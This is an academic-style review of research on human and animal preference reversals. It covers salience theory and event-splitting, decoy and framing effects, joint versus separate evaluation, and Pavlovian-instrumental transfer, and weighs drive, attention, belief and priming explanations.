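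| Linked | 66% | 0 | 0 |
| Linked | 1% | 0 | 120 |
| Independent | 11% | 125 | 120 |
| Independent | 22% | 125 | 0 |
| Independent | 44% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 23% | 0 | 120 |

When the bets are linked, the most salient event is the risky bet paying nothing while the safer one pays 120. When they are independent, it is the risky bet paying 125 while the safer one pays nothing. With δ at 0.7 and money valued in proportion to its amount, the theory predicts that people will choose the safer bet when the draws are linked and the risky bet when they are independent, even though each bet's own odds are the same in both cases.

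Several experiments seemed to confirm this prediction. But the independent version has four events instead of three, and the 125 appears twice. People may give more weight to a payoff simply because they see it more often, an effect researchers call event-splitting. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, separated the two explanations in an experiment with 296 students in Beijing. One group saw three events for linked draws and four for independent ones, as in the earlier studies. The other group always saw five events, and each payoff appeared equally often and with the same displayed probabilities.

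In the group where the number of events changed, the share choosing the risky bet was about 33 percentage points higher for independent draws, averaged over three sets of payoffs. In the group that always saw five events, the average difference was −1 point, indistinguishable from zero. By set of payoffs, that group's difference was 11 points in the predicted direction for one, roughly zero for another, and 14 points in the opposite direction for the third.

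The study also used pairs of gambles with the same average and variance, where the results are less clear. Loewenfeld and Zheng couldn't reproduce an earlier result that had favoured salience theory, although two other teams did. None of the three teams found the predicted effect once they controlled for event-splitting. In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), Loewenfeld and Zheng used a new task and found that choices overall responded to the correlation between the gambles' payoffs in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, a pattern produced by a minority of participants.

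The event-splitting effect itself is large. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) showed 400 online participants two bets in a table with a column for each event. Choices of the safer bet rose by about 19.5 percentage points when the column that favoured it was split in two. A second split added 6 or 7 points, and further splits added little. Moving part of the split event to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about 9 points.

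These results count against salience theory's account of contrasts between events, but they fit the broader attention explanation quite well. The display showed every payoff and probability, so an extra column added no information about the bets. It is also hard to see why splitting a column, or moving part of it to the right, would activate a lasting drive.

### How noise can produce systematic reversals

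If people made random errors and did nothing about them, their choices would be less consistent, but there would be no particular reason for a decoy to favour one option. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) shows that there can be a reason when people allow for their own errors. Someone who knows that their calculations are unreliable should look for other evidence of what an option is worth, and a decoy can supply some.

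For example, one bet offers an 83 per cent chance of 12 dollars and another a 67 per cent chance of 15. Both are worth about 10 dollars on average, and few people can work out in their heads which is worth more. A third bet, the decoy, is then added. A decoy with a 78 per cent chance of 10 dollars is obviously worse than the first bet on both counts, and one with a 62 per cent chance of 13 dollars is obviously worse than the second. In an earlier experiment with bets like these, about 20 per cent of choices showed the attraction effect, a reversal in which people pick whichever bet clearly beats the decoy.

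The chooser in the model makes two kinds of noisy observation. It estimates each bet's expected value, meaning its average payoff, and it makes simple comparisons, such as which of two probabilities is larger. It then picks the bet with the highest expected value given everything it has observed.

An extreme case shows why the comparisons help. Suppose each bet is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 20 dollars, and the chooser can't calculate a bet's value at all. A bet they know nothing about is worth 10 dollars on average, but one they know beats another random bet is worth 13.33 dollars on average, so they should choose the bet that beats the decoy. If they could calculate values perfectly, the comparison would add no information and the decoy would have no effect.

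Howes and colleagues show that the model earns more than one that relies on noisy calculation alone. It also produces the compromise effect, in which an extreme third option makes the middle option more popular, and the similarity effect, in which a third option takes choices away from an option that it closely resembles and equals in value. For "phantom" decoys, which are attractive but unavailable, the model's predictions match one set of experiments but contradict another. Researchers have also found context effects in birds, bees and amoeboid organisms, so these effects are unlikely to depend on anything as elaborate as wanting to justify a choice to an experimenter.

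So even a systematic reversal can come from noise. The model is close to the belief reading because in it the decoy changes the chooser's estimate of each option's value. One simple way to test the model is to print the expected value next to each bet. People who trust that figure and want only the highest average payoff should then ignore the decoy.

This explanation is less useful for the diner who orders cake from the trolley. The trolley adds no inferior dessert, so the diner has no new comparison to learn from.

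### Attention that builds up over time

In accumulation models, a person making a decision thinks about one attribute at a time and adds each option's score on it to that option's running total. The person chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold. Because the order in which attributes come to mind is partly random, the same person can choose differently on two occasions in the same context.

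In Sudeep Bhatia's associative accumulation model, which Howes and colleagues summarise, context affects how easily each attribute comes to mind. Attributes more strongly associated with the options come to mind more easily, so adding an option or making an existing one more noticeable can change the choice.

The diner's cake (7 for taste, 2 for health) and salad (4 and 7) show how this could work. If the diner thinks about taste half the time, the cake gains an average of 4.5 per moment and the salad 5.5, so the diner usually chooses the salad. If the trolley makes taste come to mind two thirds of the time, the cake gains 5.3 and the salad 5. The cake overtakes the salad when taste takes up more than five eighths of the diner's thoughts. A third option strongly associated with taste, such as ice cream, could have the same effect even if nobody ordered it.

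Other models in this family explain reversals differently. In one, options inhibit each other more strongly the closer they are, so an option that beats a nearby decoy gets a boost. In another, disadvantages count for more than advantages, and an option that doesn't beat the decoy has large disadvantages against both of its rivals. All of these models can produce the attraction effect without anything resembling a separate drive.

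### When a weight is a drive

Drives are hard to separate from attention mainly because a weighted sum of drives and a weighted sum of attributes can be the same equation. In the raffle example, the smell of the shop swapped the weights on a money drive and a drive for sweet things. If we instead call the money drive's values for the cash and the ticket their "resale value", the sweet drive's values their "sweetness", and the weights "attention", all the totals and choices stay the same.

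This works for more complicated drives too. Suppose drive *j* has activation $d_j(c)$ in context *c* and values each unit of attribute *i* at $m_{ji}$, and option *x* has $b_i(x)$ units of that attribute. Then

$$V(x, c) = \sum_j d_j(c) \sum_i m_{ji}\, b_i(x) = \sum_i \Big( \sum_j d_j(c)\, m_{ji} \Big) b_i(x)$$

A sum of drives can equal a sum of attributes whose weights depend on the context, and when it does, no experiment on choices between fixed options can favour one model over the other. A drive model makes a distinct prediction only if it has fewer drives than there are attributes. If one drive covers sweetness, creaminess and the smell of baking, a context that strengthens it must raise all three weights in fixed proportions, whereas an attention model allows each weight to change separately.

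The wine example has a similar rival explanation. The economist Richard Thaler proposed that people get pleasure from a bargain itself. A shopper with a drive for bargains might also buy the Australian wine in the store and the French wine in the restaurant. Bordalo and colleagues say that their shopper gets no such pleasure and that a good deal only draws attention to a wine's advantages. The two purchases can't show which explanation is right.

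A weight should therefore have to do more than change with context to count as a drive. Its origin is also relevant. In salience theory, the weight depends on the numbers on display and the prices people expect, so two shoppers who see the same list and expect the same prices should respond alike if they share the same δ and the same tastes. A drive built by reinforcement should depend on the outcomes of a person's past choices. If a smell increases the weight on sweetness only in people who have eaten sweet things around that smell, contrast on the menu can't explain the difference. Learned attention could still explain it, because people also learn what to look at.

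Another test is whether the weight on one attribute can change without affecting the others. If eating chocolate beforehand lowers the value of every sweet option but not of money or company, the weight on sweetness seems to have a state of its own. In salience theory, by contrast, the weights on price and quality have a fixed sum, so one can rise only if the other falls. But outcome devaluation of this kind doesn't settle the question alone, because an attention model can also fit the result with a lower fixed value for sweetness after the chocolate.

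The most informative evidence is probably what people do when the options aren't in front of them. Attention to sweetness can change how someone ranks the desserts on a menu. But if the smell of a bakery also makes them leave a restaurant that has no desserts, get directions and walk to a shop they have never visited, then something is guiding their search for options as well as their ranking of them. An attention model would need a further assumption to explain this, for example that thinking about sweetness reminds people of places to find it. If the search also continues after the smell has gone, and stops once they have eaten something sweet from any source, that assumption effectively describes a drive.

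## Human experiments on wording and on side-by-side comparison

In the best-known experiment on wording, describing the same two programmes differently reversed the majority choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that an unusual disease would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose one of two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this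 group chose the first programme.

Each student saw only one frame, so the experiment doesn't show anyone reversing a preference. But the shares choosing the first programme differed by 50 percentage points between the two groups. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently under the other frame.

### Prospect theory and the size of the effect

Tversky and Kahneman explain such results with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life saved or lost changes that value less than the one before. As a rough illustration, saving *x* people could have a value of √*x*, and losing *x* people a value of −√*x*.

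| Frame | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 = 8.2 |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20 | 2/3 × −√600 = −16.3 |

The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and distorts probabilities, but the reversal doesn't depend on either.

Prospect theory uses the same value curve in both frames and moves only the reference point. Students who read about lives saved start from 600 deaths, and students who read about deaths start from none. The theory therefore needs only one way of valuing lives. Another possible explanation is that the word "die" activates a drive to avoid losses, and that this drive favours gambles. If so, students who had just read about deaths should also take more risks to avoid losing money in an unrelated task. Prospect theory gives no reason to expect this, and the answers to the disease problem can't show whether this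 happens.

Later experiments confirmed the effect but usually found a smaller one. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis combined 230 results from 136 studies and found a reliable effect of moderate size. *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference*, by Kühberger and colleagues (1999), looked only at problems like the disease problem and found framing effects for both gains and losses. *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, by Piñon and Gambara, covered 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003, with nearly 13,500 participants, and found that wording shifted risky choices by an average of 0.44 standard deviations.

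An effect of that size may or may not reverse the majority. If the results are centred on 50 per cent, roughly 59 per cent of people choose the certain option in the gain frame and 41 per cent in the loss frame. But if 75 per cent choose it in the loss frame, about 87 per cent choose it in the gain frame, so the majority stays the same. Researchers who extended the disease problem to money and other outcomes didn't always find that the majority changed, but they reliably found that people gambled more to avoid losses than to achieve gains.

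The original wording also describes the two options unequally. In the first frame, the description of the certain programme includes the 200 people who live but omits the 400 who die, whereas the description of the gamble includes both of its outcomes. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the numbers to a simple gist, so they see a choice between saving some people and possibly saving none. Deleting the phrase about saving nobody removes this contrast, so fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the framing effect will disappear, while prospect theory still predicts it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated and extended an earlier experiment that used such deletions to compare the two theories. The theories differ on how people process numbers, and either could describe a person whose only goal was to save lives.

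### What a choice of words tells the listener

A doctor can describe the same treatment as having an 80 per cent survival rate or a 20 per cent mortality rate. People usually rate the treatment more highly when they hear the survival rate. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that this can be reasonable, because the doctor's choice of description "leaks" information. Speakers tend to mention whichever attribute is higher than usual, so they are more likely to quote a mortality rate when a treatment kills more patients than the alternatives. Speakers also tend to use positive terms for things they like.

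Suppose half of all treatments are better than usual. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80 per cent of the better treatments and 40 per cent of the others, and the mortality rate for the rest. A patient who hears a survival rate should then put the chance that the treatment is better than usual at 67 per cent, and a patient who hears a mortality rate should put it at 25 per cent, even if both want the same thing.

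A 2017 experiment by Lim Leong, McKenzie and colleagues shows that people do draw such inferences, which can produce a framing effect. Some participants read how many shots a basketball player had made, and others read how many he had missed. They then estimated the average among players in general. Those who read about shots made guessed a lower average, which makes the player look better by comparison.

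The experimenters passed each estimate to a new participant as background information, along with a neutral description of the player. The new participants rated him more highly when their information came from someone who had read about shots made. They had never seen the frame, so the pleasant or unpleasant sound of its words couldn't have affected them. Changed beliefs were therefore enough to produce the effect. The words may also have influenced the first group directly, but the result can be explained without that.

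This was attribute framing, in which the wording describes one feature of a single thing. Its average effect in Piñon and Gambara's meta-analysis was 0.26 standard deviations, clearly smaller than the effect of framing on risky choices, so an explanation of the basketball player result may not apply to the disease problem.

In the disease problem, though, the wording may change what people believe about the outcomes. People may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The gamble's outcomes involve everyone or no one, so they leave less room for this kind of reading. Suppose people expect the true number to be 50 higher than stated in each description of the first programme. They then expect that programme to save 250 people in the "saved" frame and 150 in the "die" frame, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. Someone who wanted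 only to save as many lives as possible would choose the first programme in the "saved" frame and the gamble in the "die" frame.

An experimenter can rule out this interpretation by writing "exactly 200" and saying what happens to the other 400. Researchers who have tried more exact wording disagree about how much of the effect survives, so it is unclear how many of the original 50 points come from such beliefs. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) concludes that framing effects point to adaptive processes in human judgment, not simply to irrationality. Even if some of the effect survives, prospect theory can explain it with one set of values.

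### Options judged alone and side by side

People can also reverse their preferences when the wording stays the same but they judge options side by side (joint evaluation) instead of each one alone (separate evaluation). Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered more. The difference between the single-dictionary groups was fairly weak by itself, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in ten, but the reversal as a whole was far too large to attribute to chance.

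The larger dictionary had a disadvantage, but Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, found the same pattern when one option was better in the only respect that should matter. In one study, 69 students said how much they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces, and another overfilled a 5-ounce cup with 7 ounces. In another study, 104 students priced sets of dinnerware. The small set had 24 intact pieces, and the large set had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones.

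The table gives the average prices and the salaries that 112 students offered to two programmers. The programmers differed in their grades and in how many programs they had written in a special computer language.

| Option | Judged alone | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
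| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| Programmer with 70 programs and lower grades | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Programmer with 10 programs and higher grades | $32,700 | $31,200 |

Hsee repeated the ice cream study with 98 other students, who saw life-size drawings without any measurements. This time the larger serving exactly filled its cup. Students who judged one serving alone still offered more for the smaller, overflowing one ($2.23) than for the larger one ($1.80). Students who judged the two side by side offered more for the larger one ($2.02 versus $1.81). So the effect didn't depend on a half-empty cup or on unfamiliar numbers.

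Different students made the separate judgments, and none of them knowingly preferred less ice cream. As Hsee points out, only the experimenter could see that one option was better than the other. A student who valued the smaller serving at $2.26 might have been dismayed to learn about the larger one. Because these reversals are between groups, they are already doubtful evidence of a conflict within any one person.

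### The evaluability hypothesis

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anybody can tell that a torn cover is bad. The cover therefore has more influence on their judgment when they see only one dictionary. When they see both, they notice that one has twice as many entries, and the number of entries begins to affect their judgment. The comparison helps less with the cover, because people could already judge it alone.

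In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested the first part of this explanation with an invented university entrance exam. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10. They varied the applicant's score and what the students knew about the exam.

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
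|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Every student knew that higher scores were better, and the exam mattered equally for admission in all three conditions. But when students had no information about other scores, their ratings of the best and worst applicants differed by only 0.7 points. Students who knew the average rated the applicants as two groups, one above it and one below, and those who knew the range distinguished all four. Evidently, a person can care about an attribute that has almost no effect on their judgment.

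If this causes the reversals, the right information should remove them. In an experiment by Hsee and colleagues, 202 students priced two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent, and the other held 20 and had a rating of 0.01 per cent. All the students learned that less distortion means better sound, but only some learned that most models range from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent.

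| Information about distortion | Judged | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| None | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Range for most models | Alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range for most models | Side by side | $222 | $186 |

When students were given the range of distortion ratings, they preferred the better sound in both situations. A belief explanation predicts this result when people get the same information in both contexts. A drive for large machines, or for convenience, wouldn't lose its influence just because someone learned what counts as a good distortion rating.

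The options themselves can supply the missing information. In 2014, Sher and McKenzie repeated the programmer experiment with the same two-stage method that Leong and colleagues later used for the basketball player. The first participants saw one or both candidates and estimated how many programs such applicants typically write. Their estimates depended heavily on which candidates they had seen. The experimenters gave these estimates to new participants, who each judged a single candidate, and their salary offers reproduced the reversal. These new participants had a belief about what was normal but had not compared two candidates, so a comparison can't have activated a drive in them.

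What counts as normal also depends on the category. Hsee asked 83 students to imagine a goodbye present from a friend. Some imagined a 45-dollar scarf from a shop where scarves cost 5 to 50 dollars, and others a 55-dollar coat from a shop where coats cost 50 to 500. The scarf group rated their friend as more generous, at 5.63 out of 6 against 5.00 for the coat group. Both groups knew what their present cost, so the difference is a little harder to explain by a gap in knowledge. The price range may have drawn attention to the present's position among similar goods, as attention models would suggest. The students may also have inferred something from it about the friend, who could have bought a cheaper scarf but hardly a cheaper coat.

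### Prices compared with choices

Setting a price brings other goods to mind in a similar way. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies in which people either chose between two options or said how much they would pay for each or accept to give it up. The researchers counted the option a person priced higher as the preferred one and left out ties. They expected context to affect prices less than choices, because people setting a price think about what similar things cost elsewhere.

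Each cell below shows the percentage of people who preferred the named option in the first context, followed by the percentage in the second.

| Preferred option | Contexts | When choosing | When pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three macarons a week later, over two | Wait starts now, or in 51 weeks | 43% and 88% | 76% and 88% |
| Lottery with the larger prize, real money | Give one ticket up, or take one | 58% and 93% | 90% and 93% |
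| Nearer restaurant with the lower rating | Without or with a decoy | 33% and 63% | 2% and 6% |
| Larger apartment, further from work | Without or with a decoy | 52% and 73% | 81% and 77% |

When people chose, the delay and the restaurant decoy both reversed the majority preference. The lottery and apartment results are shifts, not reversals, because more than half of people preferred the same option in both contexts. None of the differences in the pricing column was clearly larger than chance could explain.

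The macaron experiment comes closest to testing for drives. If the prospect of eating something sweet today strengthened a drive for it, people should offer more for the two early macarons as well as choose them more often. The share of people who priced the later three higher did fall, from 88 to 76 per cent, but choices shifted far more. A desire that changes what people choose but hardly changes what they would pay seems rather weak. But asking for a price may hide the effect of a craving by turning people's attention to money, as it may with the P and $ bets, or by strengthening a drive for money.

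Some of the contrast may also come from the options used. Without a decoy, only 2 per cent of people priced the nearer restaurant higher, so hardly anyone was close enough to indifference for a decoy to reverse the order of their prices. The apartments are better evidence, because about a fifth of people priced the smaller one higher and the decoy still made no clear difference.

Hsee's students reversed their preferences while setting prices, so context can affect the prices people set. This is compatible with the results of the studies of choice and pricing if market prices help only people who know them. A dictionary with more entries probably costs more, but few students could say how much more. In the studies of choice and pricing, the researchers deliberately used attributes that correlate closely with market price, such as an apartment's floor area, and the difference between choosing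 and pricing depended on that correlation.

### Moral choices with a decoy

Moral decisions seem more promising for finding competing drives, because people can feel torn between helping many and helping those they are most likely to reach. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) adapted an older experiment on bets to such decisions. In their scenario, one rescue plan after a hurricane has a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people, and another has a 30 per cent chance of saving 33. On average, the first saves 10 people and the second 9.9.

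Each participant saw such a pair twice, with a different decoy each time. One decoy had a 40 per cent chance of saving 22 people, which is clearly worse than the first plan. The other had a 25 per cent chance of saving 33, which is clearly worse than the second. Because the same people answered both versions, this experiment could show individuals reversing their choices, unlike the disease problem and the studies of separate evaluation.

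Most participants chose the same plan both times. But the 51 people in the analysis switched towards whichever plan beat the decoy in about 20 per cent of pairs, compared with 15 per cent among 150 people who chose between bets. This difference could be due to chance.

Random errors should produce as many switches in one direction as in the other. When the decoy was worse than one plan in a single respect, as in the hurricane example, 84 per cent of the switches between plans were towards that plan. The figure was 76 per cent with decoys that were worse in two respects, and 33 per cent with control decoys that were worse than both plans. So the switches were systematic, and their direction depended on which plan the decoy made look good.

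Hao and Lewis then used dilemmas with non-numerical attributes. In one, participants decided which prisoner to release, given the age of the person each had robbed and the reason for the crime, which ranged from gambling debts to medicine for a sick child. Reversals occurred too, though to varying degrees. Some of this variation arose because participants ranked the attributes differently, so a decoy that most people consider worse wasn't worse for everyone.

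The model by Howes and colleagues, in which people use decoys to make up for their own unreliable calculations, seems to explain the switches better than the idea that the decoy with a 40 per cent chance activated a drive for reliable rescues. That decoy was no more reliable than the plan it resembled, and the same arrangement of numbers produced similar switches when only money was involved. In the experiment with bets, participants who switched towards the better-looking option more often also chose bets with a higher average payoff, as one would expect if switching were a useful strategy. There was no such relationship in the experiment with rescue plans, perhaps because nearly everyone's choices were already close to the best average.

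### What people want and what they think they should choose

The strongest case for two drives comes from a 1992 experiment by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over how to share the proceeds from a vacant lot. One settlement gave them 600 dollars and the neighbour 800, and another gave each 500. When participants saw both settlements, 75 per cent found the unequal one more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal one higher. Business students showed a similar pattern with job offers, where the better-paid job paid other people even more.

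In 1998, Bazerman and two other colleagues proposed that people want equality here but think they should choose the larger payment. Someone who sees only the unequal settlement is free to resent it, but someone who sees both has to justify giving up 100 dollars to stop a neighbour getting 300 more. This is close to a drive explanation, with one disposition towards equal treatment and another towards money or defensible decisions. The conflict resembles the one between cake and fruit salad, although in that case a memory task strengthened the "want" side.

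Hsee and colleagues find the proposal appealing for disputes about money and fairness but doubt that it explains joint and separate evaluation in general. It is often hard to know beforehand which attribute people want and which they feel they should consider. For the programmers, one could argue that either grades or experience is the attribute people want. The proposal also doesn't explain why information about the range of distortion ratings removes the reversal for CD changers. For the dinnerware, it is odd to say that people want 24 intact plates and bowls but feel they should want those and seven more pieces.

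Evaluability can also explain the preference reversal in the neighbours' dispute. People can see at once that 800 dollars is more than 600, but they may not know whether 600 is a good result in such a dispute. The equal split then looks better when they judge each settlement alone, and the extra 100 dollars becomes obvious when they compare the settlements.

Evaluability and justifiability often predict the same reversal. *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation* (Lu and Hsee, 2018) gives the example of a good-looking job candidate with little experience, who does well when judged alone but loses to a plain-looking, experienced one in a direct comparison. Good looks are easy to judge without a comparison but hard to defend as a reason for hiring someone. Li and Hsee set out to separate the two explanations in 2019, which requires attributes for which they predict different results. For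 example, a file could rate each candidate's looks on an unfamiliar scale, so that the rating would be hard to judge alone and also hard to justify. The rating should then count for more in a direct comparison if only evaluability matters, but not if only justifiability matters.

Comparison can also change what an act means. In a 1993 experiment by Julie Irwin and colleagues, most people preferred cleaner air in Denver to a video recorder for their own television when they chose between them. When they considered each improvement alone, most would pay more for the video recorder. Hsee and colleagues mention the possible explanation that choosing the recorder over cleaner air would feel selfish, because it puts a small private benefit ahead of everyone else in the city. The comparison may have activated a drive to help others, but a person with a single set of values that includes not being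 selfish would make the same choices. Similarly, a dinner guest who doesn't want to be selfish might avoid the largest slice of cake only when there are smaller ones on the plate.

None of these experiments requires more than one drive to explain it, although a second drive is most plausible in the neighbours' dispute. To test for one, an experimenter could first tell people who see only one settlement that such disputes usually bring each side between 400 and 600 dollars. If they still rated the equal split higher, a lack of information about the money would no longer be a good explanation. The experimenter could then treat some of them unfairly in an unrelated game. If people have a drive for equal treatment, this should make those treated unfairly keener on the equal settlement and more willing to give up money for fairness in decisions unrelated to the dispute.

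## Learned cues and devalued rewards in animals and people

In experiments on wording and comparison, researchers don't know exactly what participants had already learned about the words or options. To avoid this problem, they can teach an animal or a person what a new cue means, then test which choices the cue changes. They can also make the reward worthless and see whether the cue still has an effect. The usual method is Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a cue that has signalled a reward increases an action that earns the same reward, even though the cue and the action were never paired in training.

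### How a transfer experiment works

Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, trained rats in two separate ways. In action training, the rats pressed one lever for a lemon-flavoured drink and another for a peppermint-flavoured one. In cue training, they heard a tone, white noise and a clicking sound, each of which signalled a different reward (the lemon drink, the peppermint drink or grain pellets). In the final test, the rats could press the levers while the sounds played, but they received no food or drink, so they could not learn during the test that pressing a lever during a particular sound produced a reward.

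Rats in such experiments typically press the lemon lever more when they hear the lemon sound. The sound and the lever have only the lemon drink in common, so the rats must have connected both with it. A plain stimulus-response habit can't explain the extra pressing, because such a habit forms when reward often follows an action in the presence of a stimulus, and the rats had never earned anything by pressing a lever during the lemon sound.

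The method also works with people. Cartoni, Moretta and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship Between Specific Pavlovian Instrumental Transfer and Instrumental Reward Probability*, let students press two buttons that earned different favourite snacks. The students also learned that two abstract pictures each predicted one of the snacks. In a group whose presses earned a snack one time in three, seeing a picture shifted presses towards the button for the predicted snack by about 25 percentage points.

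A student who otherwise pressed both buttons equally often would therefore press the left one about 75 per cent of the time when shown one picture and 25 per cent when shown the other. This is a preference reversal because the buttons still earn the same snacks. A student with a strong favourite could shift just as far and still press the same button more often.

### Specific and general transfer

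In specific transfer, a cue favours the action that earns the reward it signals. In general transfer, a cue increases actions that earn other rewards too. For example, the sound that signals grain pellets might make a rat press both levers more, although neither lever has ever produced a pellet.

Specific and general transfer depend on different parts of the brain. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, summarise experiments in which researchers damaged small areas of rats' brains. Damage to the basolateral amygdala or the shell of the nucleus accumbens abolished specific transfer, while damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala or the accumbens core abolished general transfer.

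According to studies that Panayi and Killcross review, rats that are no longer hungry lose general transfer but keep specific transfer. General transfer therefore looks rather like a drive for food of any kind, which a cue can activate and a meal can satisfy. But only specific transfer changes which of two rewards an animal works for, so it is more relevant to preference reversals.

### What happens when the reward loses its value

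To add outcome devaluation, experimenters make one reward less attractive between training and testing. They can make a rat ill after it eats a food, or let it eat that food until it has had enough. With people, they can make a drink taste bitter or announce that a currency has become worthless.

Psychologists first used this method to study actions without cues. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported that rats stopped pressing a lever for food pellets after the pellets had been paired with a toxin. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines after its reward is devalued, and a habit if it doesn't.

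In a transfer experiment, researchers can measure both how often an animal acts without the cue and how much the cue adds. In the taste-aversion studies that Panayi and Killcross review, rats ate less of a food that had been paired with illness and worked less for it, yet the food's cue still increased the action that earned that food by as much as before. If the cue worked by making rats want the food, it should have added less once they no longer wanted it.

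*Alcohol devaluation has dissociable effects on distinct components of alcohol behaviour* (Rose, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in 62 social drinkers. They chose between a key that earned points towards alcoholic drinks and one that earned points towards soft drinks. They then drank 30 ml of lager, which contained a bitter additive for half of them. Afterwards they made more choices without seeing what they had won. On some trials, a picture of lager, a soft drink or both appeared before the choice.

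Participants who had tasted the bitter lager chose alcohol less often in every later phase and drank less lager in a taste test at the end. But the lager picture increased alcohol choices in both groups. Rose and colleagues conclude that the drink's value and its cues influence choice separately, which would fit the common observation that people keep using drugs they claim not to like.

The evidence for this separation is weaker than it sounds. The picture's effect didn't differ significantly between the groups, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. An experiment with 62 people could easily miss a moderate reduction. The experimenters had also told participants that their points would earn supposedly normal drinks to take home. They didn't record what participants believed about this, so some may have disliked the bitter sample and still wanted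 a normal lager later.

### Filling up on one reward

Feeding rats one particular food until they were full gave a different result. Panayi and Killcross gave their rats free access to one of the two drinks for an hour. They then let the rats press the levers without reward for ten minutes, which brought pressing on both levers down to similar low rates. After that, they played the sounds.

In the second experiment, with 14 rats in the analysis, only one lever was available at a time. The matching sound increased pressing more than the other sounds did when the lever was for the drink the rats hadn't just had, but it had no clear advantage when the lever was for the drink they had filled up on. Even then, the sound for the other drink raised pressing above its usual rate, so the rats weren't simply too full to respond.

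A drive for peppermint could explain this result, since a rat that has satisfied that drive shouldn't respond to a peppermint cue. Panayi and Killcross prefer the explanation that, after an hour of drinking peppermint, the rat may have got so used to the taste that the sound no longer brings it to mind. They argue that a loss of value can't be responsible, because specific transfer survives both taste aversion and a general loss of hunger.

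This argument depends on comparing different experiments, and two other studies found that filling up on one food didn't abolish specific transfer. In those studies, the rats had both levers at once and were already pressing the lever for the devalued food less, which makes the cue's effect harder to isolate. In one of them, the cue for the devalued food didn't increase the matching action and only reduced the other one. A more direct test would be to give rats many tastes of peppermint, each too small to satisfy them. If specific transfer disappeared, familiarity with the taste would be the better explanation.

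### Three explanations of the cue's effect

On the drive reading, the lemon sound activates a drive for the lemon drink, and the rat presses the lever that has produced it.

On the belief reading, the cue raises the believed chance that the matching action will pay. Suppose a button pays with probability *p* and the reward is worth *v*, so each press is worth *pv*. If the cue raises the estimate from *p* to *p′*, it adds

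$$(p' - p)\,v$$

to the value of a press. For a snack worth 10, a rise from 33 to 50 per cent adds 1.7. The cue can't add anything if the button already pays every time, or if the snack has become worthless.

According to the priming explanation, the sound brings the lemon drink to mind, and the idea of the drink triggers the action that the rat learned together with it. This requires neither a desire nor a new belief. Similarly, someone who thinks of a light coming on might reach for the switch without wanting more light.

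| Change to the experiment | Drive | Belief | Priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the reward worthless | Cue effect disappears | Cue effect disappears | Cue effect remains |
| Make the action pay every time in training | Cue effect remains | Cue effect disappears | Cue effect remains |
| Convince people that the cue is uninformative | Cue effect remains | Cue effect disappears | Cue effect remains |

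The taste-aversion experiments in rats therefore favour priming over both other explanations. The results in people are more mixed, and several point towards an explanation based on beliefs.

### Do cues change what people expect?

Cartoni and colleagues designed their experiment to test the belief explanation. Their analysis included 23 students whose presses earned a reward about a third of the time and 17 whose presses always did. If that explanation were right, the pictures should have had little or no effect on the second group, because their chance of a reward was already 100 per cent.

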